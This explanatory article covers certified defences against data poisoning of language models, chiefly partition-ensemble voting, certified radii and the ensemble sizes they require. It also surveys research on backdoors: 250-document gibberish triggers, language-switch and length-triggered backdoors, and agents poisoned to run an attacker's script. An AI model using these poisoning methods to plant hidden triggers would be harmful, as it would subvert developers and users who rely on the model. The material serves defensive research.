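# What it costs to certify language models against realistic amounts of poisoned training data, using ensembles trained on separate parts of the data

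## What does an ensemble trained on separate parts of the data guarantee?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds, removes or alters training examples so that the trained machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wishes, without touching the model directly. Anyone who trains a large language model runs this risk, because much of the text comes from strangers. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey of such attacks, that an attacker can put corrupted material on the web and wait for a web crawler to collect it.

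Some poisoning plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Goldblum and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels a stop sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit sign, and language models that produce offensive text after a certain phrase. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so a developer who does not know the trigger will probably see nothing wrong in routine testing.

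The evidence for most defences comes from testing them against known attacks. Developers filter out suspicious examples, or change the training procedure so that bad examples have less effect, and then test the result. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of image classifiers, calls these empirical defences and says they are "often broken by more advanced, adaptive attacks", meaning attacks designed by people who know the defence and how to get around it.

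A certificate is a proof that the output for one input would stay the same under any change to the training data within a stated poisoning budget (the number of examples that the attacker may add, remove or alter). Its certified radius, r, is the largest number of added or removed examples that the proof covers for that input. The proof does not depend on how the attacker chose or wrote the examples, so the certificate also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

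### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) showed how to get such certificates for neural networks of any design. The paper covered image classifiers, and researchers have since applied the method to language models. The operator divides the training data into S separate parts, called shards, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every answer. Each model is called a voter, and together they form a partition ensemble.

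A hash function assigns each example to a shard by turning it into a whole number and taking the remainder after dividing by S. Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values of each image. The function can be this crude, and the attacker may know it, but it must depend only on the example itself, not on its place in the file or on the file's other contents. If the operator instead assigned documents to shards in rotation, inserting one document at the top would push every later document into the next shard, and every voter would change.

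Training on the same shard must always produce the same voter. The result of ordinary training depends on the order of the examples and on random numbers, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples within each shard and fixed the random seed using the shard's number. They also found that the code they had reused rescaled every image with constants computed from the whole training set, so one added image would have slightly changed the data every voter learned from. They recomputed the constants for each shard. With text, a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into the units a model processes) would cause the same problem if the operator fitted it to the whole corpus.

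Each voter answers the question, and the most common answer wins. Ties go to whichever answer comes first in an order the operator fixed beforehand.

If one poisoned example is added, the hash sends it to a single shard. The other shards stay the same, and because training is deterministic, they produce the same voters, which cast the same votes. Adding or removing one example can therefore change at most one vote. Altering an example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the old version leaves one shard and the new version may land in another.

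The proof assumes that a voter whose shard contains poison gives whatever answer suits the attacker best. This is pessimistic, since a single bad example among thousands will seldom change a model's answer. But it avoids having to prove how much one example can change the result, which nobody knows how to do for neural networks in general. The proof also assumes the worst about where the poison lands. Ten poisoned examples in one shard would corrupt only one voter, but an attacker who knows the hash can place them in ten different shards, so the certificate has to allow for ten corrupted voters.

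Suppose a bank's assistant is an ensemble of seven voters that must either hold or release a payment. Five vote to hold and two to release, so the vote margin (votes for the winner minus votes for the runner-up) is three. If an attacker turns one voter from "hold" to "release", the count becomes four to three and the payment stays held. If the attacker turns a second voter, the count becomes three to four and the payment is released. The certified radius of this answer is one, meaning that adding any single document can't change it. Altering a single document might, because that could turn two voters. Even a unanimous vote can withstand the loss of only three of the seven voters, and this limit of about half the ensemble is the source of the cost of certification.

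The radius can depend on how ties are broken. If four voters choose "hold", two "release" and one "ask a manager", turning one voter from "hold" to "release" ties those two answers at three votes each. The radius is then one if "hold" comes before "release" in the fixed order, and zero otherwise.

### Reading the guarantee from the poisoned side

Levine and Feizi prove that if an ensemble trained on a given dataset has a large enough margin, an ensemble trained on a poisoned version of that dataset gives the same answer. An operator's ensemble, however, may already have been trained on poisoned data, and a clean version of that data may not exist.

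The theorem also applies when the training set used is already poisoned. It measures the distance between two training sets by counting the examples that appear in only one of them, so the order of the sets doesn't matter. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, restate the result as holding for every training set within the permitted distance of the one actually used. If the attacker kept to the budget, the unpoisoned set is one of these. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, also stress that the method does not assume clean training data.

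Suppose the bank's operator sees a vote of five to two for holding the payment, and one poisoned document got into the data. The document is in only one shard, so without it at most one voter would have answered differently, making the vote four to three at worst. The unpoisoned ensemble would also have held the payment, and the operator can know this without finding the document or knowing that it exists.

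The guarantee depends on the budget, which is the number of documents the attacker is assumed to have poisoned. An attacker with six documents in six different shards could produce a vote of six to one for release. The operator would compute a radius of two, and the certificate would be valid for an attacker with two documents but not for this one. The operator could not tell from the vote count that there were six. A realistic budget has to come from evidence about attacks, such as the finding that about 250 documents can backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

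A less obvious weakness is that an attacker can destroy the proof with fewer examples than it takes to change the answer. Suppose the clean vote would have been five to two and the attacker changes one vote, so the operator sees four to three. The answer is still right, but a one-vote margin is too small to certify it against even one poisoned example. The radii that Levine and Feizi report come from ensembles trained on standard image collections that nobody had deliberately poisoned, so they measure how much poison an answer would survive, not how much an operator could still certify after an attack.

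### Where triggers fit in

The proof holds for any input, including a payment request that contains a trigger phrase. In that case it compares the operator's ensemble with one trained without the poisoned documents, when both receive the same request with the trigger. Voters trained without those documents have not learned to connect the phrase with releasing money, and will usually treat it as a few odd words. A large enough margin proves that the operator's ensemble gave the same answer to the triggered request as the ensemble without poison would have given. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* defines the guarantee against backdoors this way, with the trigger present in both cases. Wang and Feizi add a necessary condition, that the trigger must not succeed by itself against a model with no poison in its training data.

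The 2022 study also measured how a trigger affects the certificates. Its ensembles used bagging, which differs from partitioning in that each of 1,000 classifiers learns from a random sample of the data and the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The trigger was a white patch, two pixels by two, in the corner of the test image. On STL10, a collection of labelled photographs, the average number of poisoned examples certified was 70.3 for ordinary images and 69.9 for images with the patch. On the larger CIFAR-10 collection, the averages were 359.0 and 357.5. The differences are small because a patch that small hardly ever changes a classifier's prediction. A whole sentence inserted into a prompt could well change more votes, but the experiment does not show how many.

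A partition ensemble gives no protection against an input that misleads unpoisoned models. If the added sentence claims the manager has already approved the payment, unpoisoned voters might also vote to release the money. The clean and poisoned ensembles would then both release it, and the certificate would be correct that poisoning made no difference.

This explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) states that existing defences that work with any type of model either could not handle backdoors or lacked effective certificates, whereas Wang and Feizi hold that voting schemes do protect against backdoors. But *BagFlip* counts the change to the input as part of the attack, so it makes a stronger demand: the request with the trigger should get the answer that a clean model gives to the request without it. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi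 and D'Antoni, 2023) addresses this demand by training networks on separate parts of the data and applying to them a further kind of proof that covers changes to the input.

Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors, along with prompt-based attacks, as open challenges, and do not treat the trigger as a separate power of the attacker. Their caution is justified for the stronger demand. But their certificates still hold when a prompt contains a trigger, because their proof fixes the prompt, varies the training data, and applies to any prompt.

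The operator has to count the votes on each incoming prompt, because a large average radius on ordinary test prompts is no evidence about a trigger phrase that no tester has tried. The certificate also covers only data that went through the hash. Ghitu and Wicker split only the fine-tuning data. Their voters all start from the same base model, pretrained on a large body of text, so poison in that text would reach every voter.

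### Stability and validity

An image classifier returns one label, so a changed answer is easy to identify. A language model writes a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), each depending on those before it, and many strings may be equally good answers. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish two kinds of certificate.

A stability certificate guarantees that the output does not change at all. For example, a model might correctly give the laboratory instruction to add 2.3 g of copper sulphate and heat the solution to 60°C. A poisoned model might instead write 2.2 g, a slightly different compound and 59°C. The two instructions look similar, but every detail matters, so the output must be identical. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so a certificate for the tenth token is useful only if the first nine are secure too. A passage is therefore certified only against as much poisoning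 as its least robust token can withstand.

A validity certificate guarantees that the output does not become one particular harmful token, phrase or action. For example, if a user asks how to clean a kitchen surface, it does not matter whether the answer begins with "You" or "To", but it must not tell the user to mix bleach with ammonia, which gives off toxic gas.

The same vote can guarantee validity without guaranteeing stability. Suppose seven voters choose the word that follows "bleach and": three say "water", three say "warm", one says "a" and none says "ammonia". One turned voter can change the winner from "water" to "warm", so the stability radius is zero. To make "ammonia" win, the attacker has to raise it from zero votes past both leading words. Turning one voter gives it one vote, and turning two gives it at best a three-way tie at two votes each. Against this particular harm, the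 ensemble is certain to withstand one poisoned example, and two if the tie-breaking order puts "ammonia" last.

A certified answer can still be wrong. Both certificates protect the answer that the clean ensemble would have given (or, for validity, rule out one that it would not have given), and the clean ensemble may be wrong. Levine and Feizi's main measure, certified accuracy, therefore counts a test image only if the ensemble labels it correctly and the certificate covers the budget in question. In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 voters, each on 100 examples of an assistant choosing among software tools. For the median request, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples to cause a different valid tool call, which is close to the most that 500 voters can certify. Yet the ensemble picked the right tool for only 67% of requests.

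Agreement among voters can be a sign that they have learned little. If every voter ignored its shard and always refused, they would all agree, and the ensemble would have the largest possible certified radius on every prompt. Ghitu and Wicker saw a mild form of this in their text experiments, where certified radii rose for later parts of the answers because the voters fell back on the same stock refusals. They expect the effect to grow with the number of shards, since each voter has less to learn from.

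## How many models does it take to certify a given number of poisoned examples?

The certificate depends only on the vote counts, not on why the models agree. An operator who knows how many poisoned examples to guard against, and roughly how large a majority to expect, can therefore work out how many models to train.

### The radius formula

Levine and Feizi prove a formula for the certified radius of a single answer. Let n(w) be the number of votes for the winning answer w, and n(c) the number for some other answer c. Let b(c) be 1 if c comes before w in the fixed order for breaking ties, and 0 if it comes after. Then

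r = ⌊ ( n(w) − max [ n(c) + b(c) ] ) / 2 ⌋

The maximum runs over all answers other than w, including answers with no votes, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number.

To prove it, suppose that two training sets differ by k added or removed examples. Each of these can change at most one vote, so at most k votes differ. The worst case for the winner is that k voters leave it and all join the same rival c. The winner then has n(w) − k votes and the rival has n(c) + k. The winner still wins if

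n(w) − k ≥ n(c) + k + b(c)

because it must be one vote ahead of a rival that would win a tie, but only level with a rival that would lose one. Rearranging gives 2k ≤ n(w) − n(c) − b(c). This has to hold for every rival, and the largest whole number k for which it does is r.

If the attacker changes one vote more than that, the inequality fails for at least one rival, and an attacker with full control of r + 1 of the winner's voters could make that rival win. The formula is therefore exact if we assume that one poisoned example is enough to control a voter, and improving on it requires knowing more about how the voters learn. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) similarly proves that its threshold for bagging is the best possible without assumptions about the learning algorithm. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition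 Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues) argues that treating the voters as black boxes makes the guarantees overly conservative. Its own certificates, for attacks that change only labels, take the voters' inner workings into account.

The tie-break term b matters only when the vote margin is even. In the bank's vote of four, two and one, it can lower the radius from one to zero. It can also lower the radius of a unanimous vote by one. Suppose that all 500 voters of a larger ensemble choose "hold". An attacker who turns 250 of them to "release" produces a tie, and if "release" comes before "hold" in the tie-break order, the bank pays. The radius is therefore 249, since the formula gives (500 − 1)/2 = 249.5, rounded down. It would be 250 only if "hold" came before every other possible answer. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of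 perhaps 50,000, and only one token can be first in the order, so an operator with 500 voters should count on 249. With 501 voters, a unanimous vote certifies 250 changes in any order.

Under Ghitu and Wicker's simpler rule, a margin of at least 2k + 1 certifies k changes. The rule assumes that the rival wins every tie, so its radius is either equal to the full formula's or one less.

### From the radius to the size of the ensemble

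Write μ for the vote margin as a share of the number of voters S, so that the margin is μS. To certify r changes under any tie-breaking order, the margin must be at least 2r + 1. The ensemble therefore needs

S ≥ (2r + 1) / μ

If only two answers receive votes, μ = 0.5 means the voters split 75% to 25%, and μ = 0.2 means they split 60% to 40%.

| Examples added or removed (r) | Voters needed if all agree (μ = 1) | Voters needed at μ = 0.5 | Voters needed at μ = 0.2 |
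|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 19 | 38 | 95 |
| 250 | 501 | 1,002 | 2,505 |
| 500 | 1,001 | 2,002 | 5,005 |
| 40,000 | 80,001 | 160,002 | 400,005 |

Nine poisoned examples is the largest budget that Ghitu and Wicker tried on their ensembles of 20 voters, which can hardly certify more. In another experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters, and 40,000 is how many an attacker might be able to place in a web-scale corpus. The row for 500 also covers an attacker who replaces 250 existing documents, as explained below.

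The column for unanimous voters gives a lower limit that few operators could rely on. If 500 of 501 voters agree and one dissents, the margin is 499 and the radius drops to 249, just short of a budget of 250. Levine and Feizi's image classifiers were far from unanimous. With 3,000 voters on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they could certify half of the test images against 509 insertions or removals, which corresponds to a margin of about a third of the votes. With unanimous voters, the radius would have been 1,499.

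The operator chooses S, but μ differs from one input to the next. An ensemble of 1,002 voters certifies 250 changes for inputs where μ is at least 0.5 and fewer for the rest, such as 99 at μ = 0.2. The number of voters needed to certify a given number of changes therefore depends on which answers need the certificate. A bank might require it for every payment and accept a lower radius for small talk.

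### The share of the training data

The radius is a number of examples, but people often describe attacks by the percentage of the training data that the attacker controls. If the training set has N examples and each shard holds m of them on average, there are S = N/m voters. Since even a unanimous vote certifies only about S/2 changes, the largest share of the training set that a partition ensemble can certify is

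(S/2) / N = 1 / (2m)

The size of the training set cancels out, so the limit depends only on the shard size. With 100 examples per shard, as in Ghitu and Wicker's ensemble of 500 voters, the limit is 0.5% of the training data. With 1,000 examples it is 0.05%, and with 10,000 it is 0.005%. When the voters are not unanimous, the share is μ/(2m).

If an operator collects twice as much data and keeps the shards the same size, the ensemble has twice as many voting models and can certify against twice as many poisoned examples. This helps against an attacker who can write at most 250 documents, but not against one who controls a fixed share of the sources, because the number of poisoned documents doubles too. To certify against a larger share, the operator has to make the shards smaller, so each model trains on less data.

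Levine and Feizi took this to its extreme in an experiment with 13,007 images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7. They assumed that an attacker could change the labels but not the images. They first sorted the images into two groups by appearance, without using the labels, and then gave each voter one labelled image from which to guess which group was the 1s and which the 7s. With m = 1, a certificate can cover at most 50% of the training set. The ensemble classified 95.5% of the test images correctly, and for each of these the certificate covered 5,952 changed labels, or 45.8% of the training set. Voters can learn from one example only if almost nothing remains to be learned, and here nearly everything had already been learned from the trusted, unlabelled images.

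Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, suspect that no other kind of defence can beat this limit by more than a constant factor. For a given input, let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which any learning method could answer it reliably. They conjecture that with a training set of N examples, an attacker who can add and remove a number of examples proportional to N/n can reduce any method to guessing on that input.

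They prove it for three simplified problems. In one, there are K possible inputs with unrelated labels, so a learner can only memorise them. The learner needs a number of examples proportional to K to have a reasonable chance of seeing a particular input. But that input appears only about N/K times in a training set of N examples, so an attacker who relabels those few copies corrupts all the evidence about its label. The other two problems are matching groups to labels and telling apart classes whose examples follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around a centre. No proof exists for language models or for neural networks in general.

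Wang and colleagues point out that partition ensembles have the same form of limit. An ensemble's radius is about μN/(2m), so it comes within a constant factor of the conjectured maximum if each voter uses the most data-efficient learning method and m is close to n. The constant still affects the cost of training, because a defence that needed 50 voters where this one needs 501 would be much cheaper, even though it would be no better in the conjecture's terms.

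The conjecture also suggests improving certification by using voters that need fewer examples. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding automatically altered copies of the training images, such as rotated or recoloured ones, to each voter's training. On CIFAR-10, the voters then reached about the same accuracy with half the data, so the researchers could use twice as many voters, and the certified number of poisoned examples roughly doubled at similar accuracy. On a dataset of German traffic signs, the voters needed only a quarter to a third of the data, and the certified number more than tripled.

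### Insertions and replacements

All these figures count each addition or removal as one change. An attacker who publishes 250 new web pages makes 250 additions, which can affect at most 250 shards. An attacker who edits 250 pages already in the corpus makes 500 changes, because each edit counts as a removal and an addition. Certifying against those edits therefore requires a radius of 500, which takes 1,001 models voting unanimously instead of the 501 needed for 250 additions.

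The proof has to count both of the shards this attack changes, because it assumes the worst about every changed shard. Removing one clean document from a shard would normally have little effect, since it adds no poison there and the model trained on that shard will probably answer as before.

The doubling disappears if the edit cannot move the example to a different shard. When the attacker can change only labels, the operator can easily ensure this by hashing the image without its label. Each changed label then affects one shard, and 501 unanimous voters certify 250 changed labels. An operator fine-tuning a language model could hash only the prompt, so that an example with an altered response stays in the same shard. With web pages, the operator could hash the address, and 250 edited pages would then affect at most 250 shards. If the attacker can change what is hashed, by rewriting the prompt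 or moving the page to a new address, the example can change shards and the operator must again count two changes.

If the images are certain to stay the same, the operator does not need a hash to assign them to shards. Levine and Feizi sorted the images and assigned them to the shards in turn, which would be unsafe if an attacker could insert an image. This makes the shards equal in size, whereas hashing leaves some larger than others. With 3,000 models on MNIST, this method raised the number of changed labels that they could certify for half of the test images from 606 to 645.

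An attack that only adds documents can also end up replacing them if the operator cuts the corpus to a fixed number of documents. Each poisoned document that gets in may then push out a clean one from another shard, so a single insertion can change two shards. Certifying against 250 insertions would then again require a radius of 500.

Papers on certification differ in what they count as one change to the training data, so their figures are not always comparable. Jia and colleagues count adding, removing or modifying an example as one change each. Their bagging ensemble labelled 91.1% of MNIST test images correctly, with a certificate that holds even if the attacker modifies 100 training examples. A partition ensemble that hashes whole examples would need a radius of 200 to cover the same attack, because it counts each modification as a removal and an addition.

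In bagging, the random samples overlap, so one poisoned example can reach many voters. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces the random sampling with a hash-based rule that limits how many voters each example can influence. As with replacements, if each of r changes can affect d voters, the ensemble needs (2dr + 1)/μ voters. For 250 changes and d = 2, that is again at least 1,001.

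### Counting votes for one harmful answer

A close vote between two harmless answers matters less for a validity certificate. Ghitu and Wicker's method for computing these certificates, Targeted Partition Aggregation, searches for the smallest number of poisoned examples with which an attacker could make the harmful answer win.

Suppose 100 voters choose the next word, and 40 vote for A, 30 for B, 20 for C, 10 for D and none for the harmful word. Stability depends only on the gap between A and B. If the attacker switches five voters from A to B, the two words tie at 35, so the stability radius is five if A wins the tie and four if B does.

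To make the harmful word win, the attacker should always take votes from the leading word, since each such vote raises the harmful word and lowers its strongest rival. The first ten come from A, which brings A level with B at 30 and gives the harmful word 10. The attacker then has to lower A and B together. After 14 more changed votes, for a total of 24, the harmful word has 24 votes and wins, ahead of A and B with 23 each, C with 20 and D with 10.

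An attack that changed 23 votes would have failed. The harmful word would have had 23 votes, so the attacker would have had to bring both A and B down to 23 or fewer to stop them from beating it. That would have meant taking 17 votes from A and seven from B, 24 in all. The ensemble therefore certifies 23 changes for validity, regardless of the tie-breaking order, compared with four or five for stability.

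Ghitu and Wicker state the boundary in two ways. The theorem in the main text covers budgets smaller than the number their algorithm computes, while the version in the appendix also covers a budget equal to it. The main text is right. For this vote the algorithm computes 24, and 24 changed votes are enough for the attack to succeed, so the certificate covers 23.

The same reasoning gives a general test. Let n(t) be the votes for the harmful answer t, and let b(c) now be 1 if c comes before t in the tie-breaking order and 0 otherwise. After k changes, t has at most n(t) + k votes. The attacker must remove from every other answer whatever it has above the level at which t would beat it. The certificate covers k changes if this adds up to more than k votes:

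Σ max(0, n(c) − n(t) − k + b(c)) > k

where the sum is over all answers other than t. The validity radius is the largest k that passes.

Researchers who study elections had already solved this problem as a question about bribery. *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* describes a method by Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra for deciding whether someone with a limited number of bribes can make a chosen candidate win. The briber pays one supporter of a current winner to switch, and repeats this for as long as the chosen candidate is behind. The method is this simple only because all votes count equally. When some votes weigh more than others, *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* explains, the briber must choose between paying the leader's supporters and paying the heaviest voters. An operator who gave more accurate models extra weight would face the same complication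 in computing a certificate, although a computer could still do it quickly.

The validity certificate's gain over stability depends on how the votes divide. The two radii below are for 100 voters and a harmful answer with no votes. Two values appear where the result depends on the tie-breaking order.

| Votes for the harmless answers | Stability radius | Validity radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49 or 50 | 49 or 50 |
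| 80, 20 | 29 or 30 | 39 or 40 |
| 60, 40 | 9 or 10 | 33 |
| 50, 50 | 0 | 33 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 4 or 5 | 23 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 19 or 20 |

If all the voters agree, both certificates reach the same limit of about S/2 poisoned examples. No vote can exceed this limit, because an attacker who controls more than half of the voters can make that majority output the harmful answer. Certifying even validity against 250 poisoned examples therefore takes about 500 voters.

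Validity loses less radius when the voters disagree. If the votes split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, an operator would need 5,010 voters to certify that 250 poisoned examples leave the word unchanged, but only about 1,080 to certify that they cannot produce the harmful one. Disagreement about harmless words still reduces the validity radius, because the harmful word can then win with fewer votes. If the votes divide evenly among four harmless words, the radius is only about a fifth of S.

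The advantage also shrinks when the harmful answer already has support. If the harmful word in the vote of 40, 30, 20 and 10 is D, the attacker starts with ten votes, and the radius falls from 23 to 16 or 17. If the harmful word is B, the runner-up, the validity radius equals the stability radius. When several answers would be harmful, the attacker can aim for the easiest, so the smallest of their radii applies. In their tool-calling experiment, Ghitu and Wicker treated every other valid tool call as harmful, which makes validity nearly as demanding as stability. The median radius was still close to S/2, because the voters hardly disagreed.

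Ghitu and Wicker certify an answer of many tokens using the smallest radius of any token. If 1,002 voters choose most words of an answer with μ = 0.5 but one word with μ = 0.2, the certificate for the complete text covers 99 changes instead of 250. To keep the full radius, the operator must choose S for the word on which the voters agree least. For validity, this rule is stricter than necessary if the aim is to block one exact phrase. The attacker has to win the vote on every token of that phrase, so the ensemble only needs to withstand the attack on one of them.

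## How many poisoned documents does an attack need, and how many could an attacker place?

The number of voters depends on the radius, and the radius worth certifying depends on the attacker. Two quantities could be taken as a realistic poisoning budget. The attack threshold is the number of poisoned examples with which researchers have successfully attacked a single model. The attacker's capacity is the largest number of poisoned examples that an attacker could get into the training data.

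A certificate has to cover the number of documents an attacker could place, because someone who can publish the 250 web pages that an attack needs can probably publish 300. The number an attack needs still helps in judging whether a small certified radius is worth having. If attacks with 50 documents never work on a single model, a certificate for 50 documents rules out few attacks that were likely to succeed.

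Researchers have measured thresholds far more carefully than capacities.

### Backdoors from 250 documents

Earlier experiments on poisoned pretraining data assumed the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed percentage means more poisoned documents, and attacks on the largest models looked impractical. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough regardless of model size.

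The researchers pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset, with between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. Each dataset had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random, and every combination was run with three random seeds, for 72 models.

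The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests shows up only once the model has learned to refuse them. They detected gibberish using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is from one token to the next. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

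With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The attack failed with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger datasets gave no protection partly because larger models learn more from each example, which would counteract the dilution of the poison by clean text. Dilution is weak even when the model stays the same size, since training on twice the usual data instead of half, a fourfold difference in clean text, made little difference to the attack.

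The experiment clearly rules out a threshold that grows in proportion to the training data. With such growth, an attack that needed 250 documents at 600 million parameters would have needed about 5,400 at 13 billion. The experiment is weaker evidence against slow growth, because the researchers tried no number between 100 and 250. A threshold that grew with the fifth root of the dataset size could have risen from 130 to 240 over the same range without changing the outcome of any run. The course of training gives some evidence against slow growth, because in the runs with 500 poisoned documents, models of all sizes acquired the backdoor after training on roughly the same number of them.

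### Number against percentage

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues varied the percentage of poisoned data directly. They continued pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a published checkpoint (a copy saved during training) at the halfway point, and poisoned between 0.1% and 5% of the new data. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The attacks had similar success rates once the model had trained on the same number of poisoned examples, regardless of the percentage.

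The attacks did need more poisoned examples in total when many were packed into each batch, the group of examples a model learns from in one step. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. In a further test, they trained three Pythia checkpoints on nothing but poisoned batches. The backdoor worked well after about four batches, whether the model had previously read 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean text. Four batches hold about 4,100 examples, many times more than 250, but the model took only four steps on them. Poison from the web would be spread thinly across batches, so an attacker would need fewer examples than if they were packed together.

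Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, where the language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success at all three dataset sizes they tried. Ninety examples make up 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

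They then had a program search for simple formulas that fit these results. For language switching in GPT-3.5 it found

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. Solving for β gives

β = [ ln ln(n/2) − ln ln(1/success rate) ] / ln(1/0.9)

The formula includes the dataset size, n, only as the logarithm of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. For 80% success, it gives about 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 37 in a dataset of 100,000. The experiments needed 50 to 90, so the formula describes the threshold's growth better than its level. For Pythia, the search returned a formula without n, though the amount of clean text before the poison varied only about fourfold in that test. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit equally well over the range they studied.

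Another group's results support the same conclusion, although the group reported them as percentages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The attack used no trigger. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

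Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so each percentage of poison corresponds to a number of poisoned tokens. When poison made up 0.01% of the data, the smallest model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference for the chosen company rose by 9.5 percentage points. At 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model trained on about 284,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference rose by 11.1 points. The amounts of poison and the effects are close, although the percentages differ by a factor of ten. Other pairs match less well. The 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points after about 600,000 poisoned tokens, while the largest model shifted by only 11.2 points after about 520,000. Still, for this kind of poisoning, which is quite unlike a gibberish backdoor, the amount of poison predicts the shift much better than the percentage does.

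### What moves the threshold

The figure of 250 applies to one behaviour and one way of training. The number of poisoned examples needed also depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far a model's weights move at each step. With 1,000 fine-tuning examples, Souly and colleagues needed 90 poisoned ones for the attack on GPT-3.5 to succeed more than 80% of the time at the lowest learning rate they tried, and 20 at a rate sixteen times higher. Attacks on Llama also needed fewer poisoned examples at higher rates.

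An attack's success also depends on when the poisoned examples appear in training. When all of Llama's poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, later training on 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate close to zero. Poison at the very end worked if there were at least 100 poisoned examples and the learning rate stayed constant, but it did poorly if the learning rate fell towards the end, as it does in many training runs. Evenly spread poison was the most effective, and an attacker who posts documents on the web will usually get a roughly even spread.

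Clean examples that contradict the backdoor weaken it faster than unrelated ones. Souly and colleagues tested this with a stand-in for alignment training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to behave well. They took two GPT-3.5 models with the German backdoor and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples almost eliminated the backdoor.

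Alignment training includes many examples of refusing harmful requests, so it may well weaken a backdoor that makes a model comply with them. But it contains nothing about releasing a particular bank payment when a particular phrase appears, so it may not weaken a backdoor that does this. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the gibberish backdoors from 250 documents would survive the full training of a chat assistant.

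In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to give an attacker's chosen answer whenever the input reached a certain length, so the attack needed no trigger phrase. With 90 poisoned examples, it succeeded 91.43% of the time on average, with a reported spread of 8.49 points. In separate tests, it nearly always succeeded on models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. It also worked when the researchers trained only adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed.

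The threshold of 90 is close to the numbers for GPT-3.5, but the success rates are not directly comparable. Wen and colleagues did much of their testing on classification, and in their news-topic task an unpoisoned model already chose the attacker's answer for 25% of the triggering inputs, whereas an unpoisoned model almost never switches to German.

Ordinary training data contains long inputs with correct answers, which contradict this backdoor. When Wen and colleagues added 100 such inputs, the success rate fell to 78.1% for a backdoor that required one exact length, but was still 94.9% for one that fired at any length above a limit. Much of a backdoor can also remain after clean training on an unrelated task. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* gives a success rate of roughly 40% after substantial retraining of this kind.

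### Backdoors that run commands

Teaching a model to output gibberish is easy but does the attacker little good. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor in fully trained agents, intended to make them download and run a script from the attacker's server. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained them on clean data to operate a computer by typing commands. This later training included worked examples, human preferences and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

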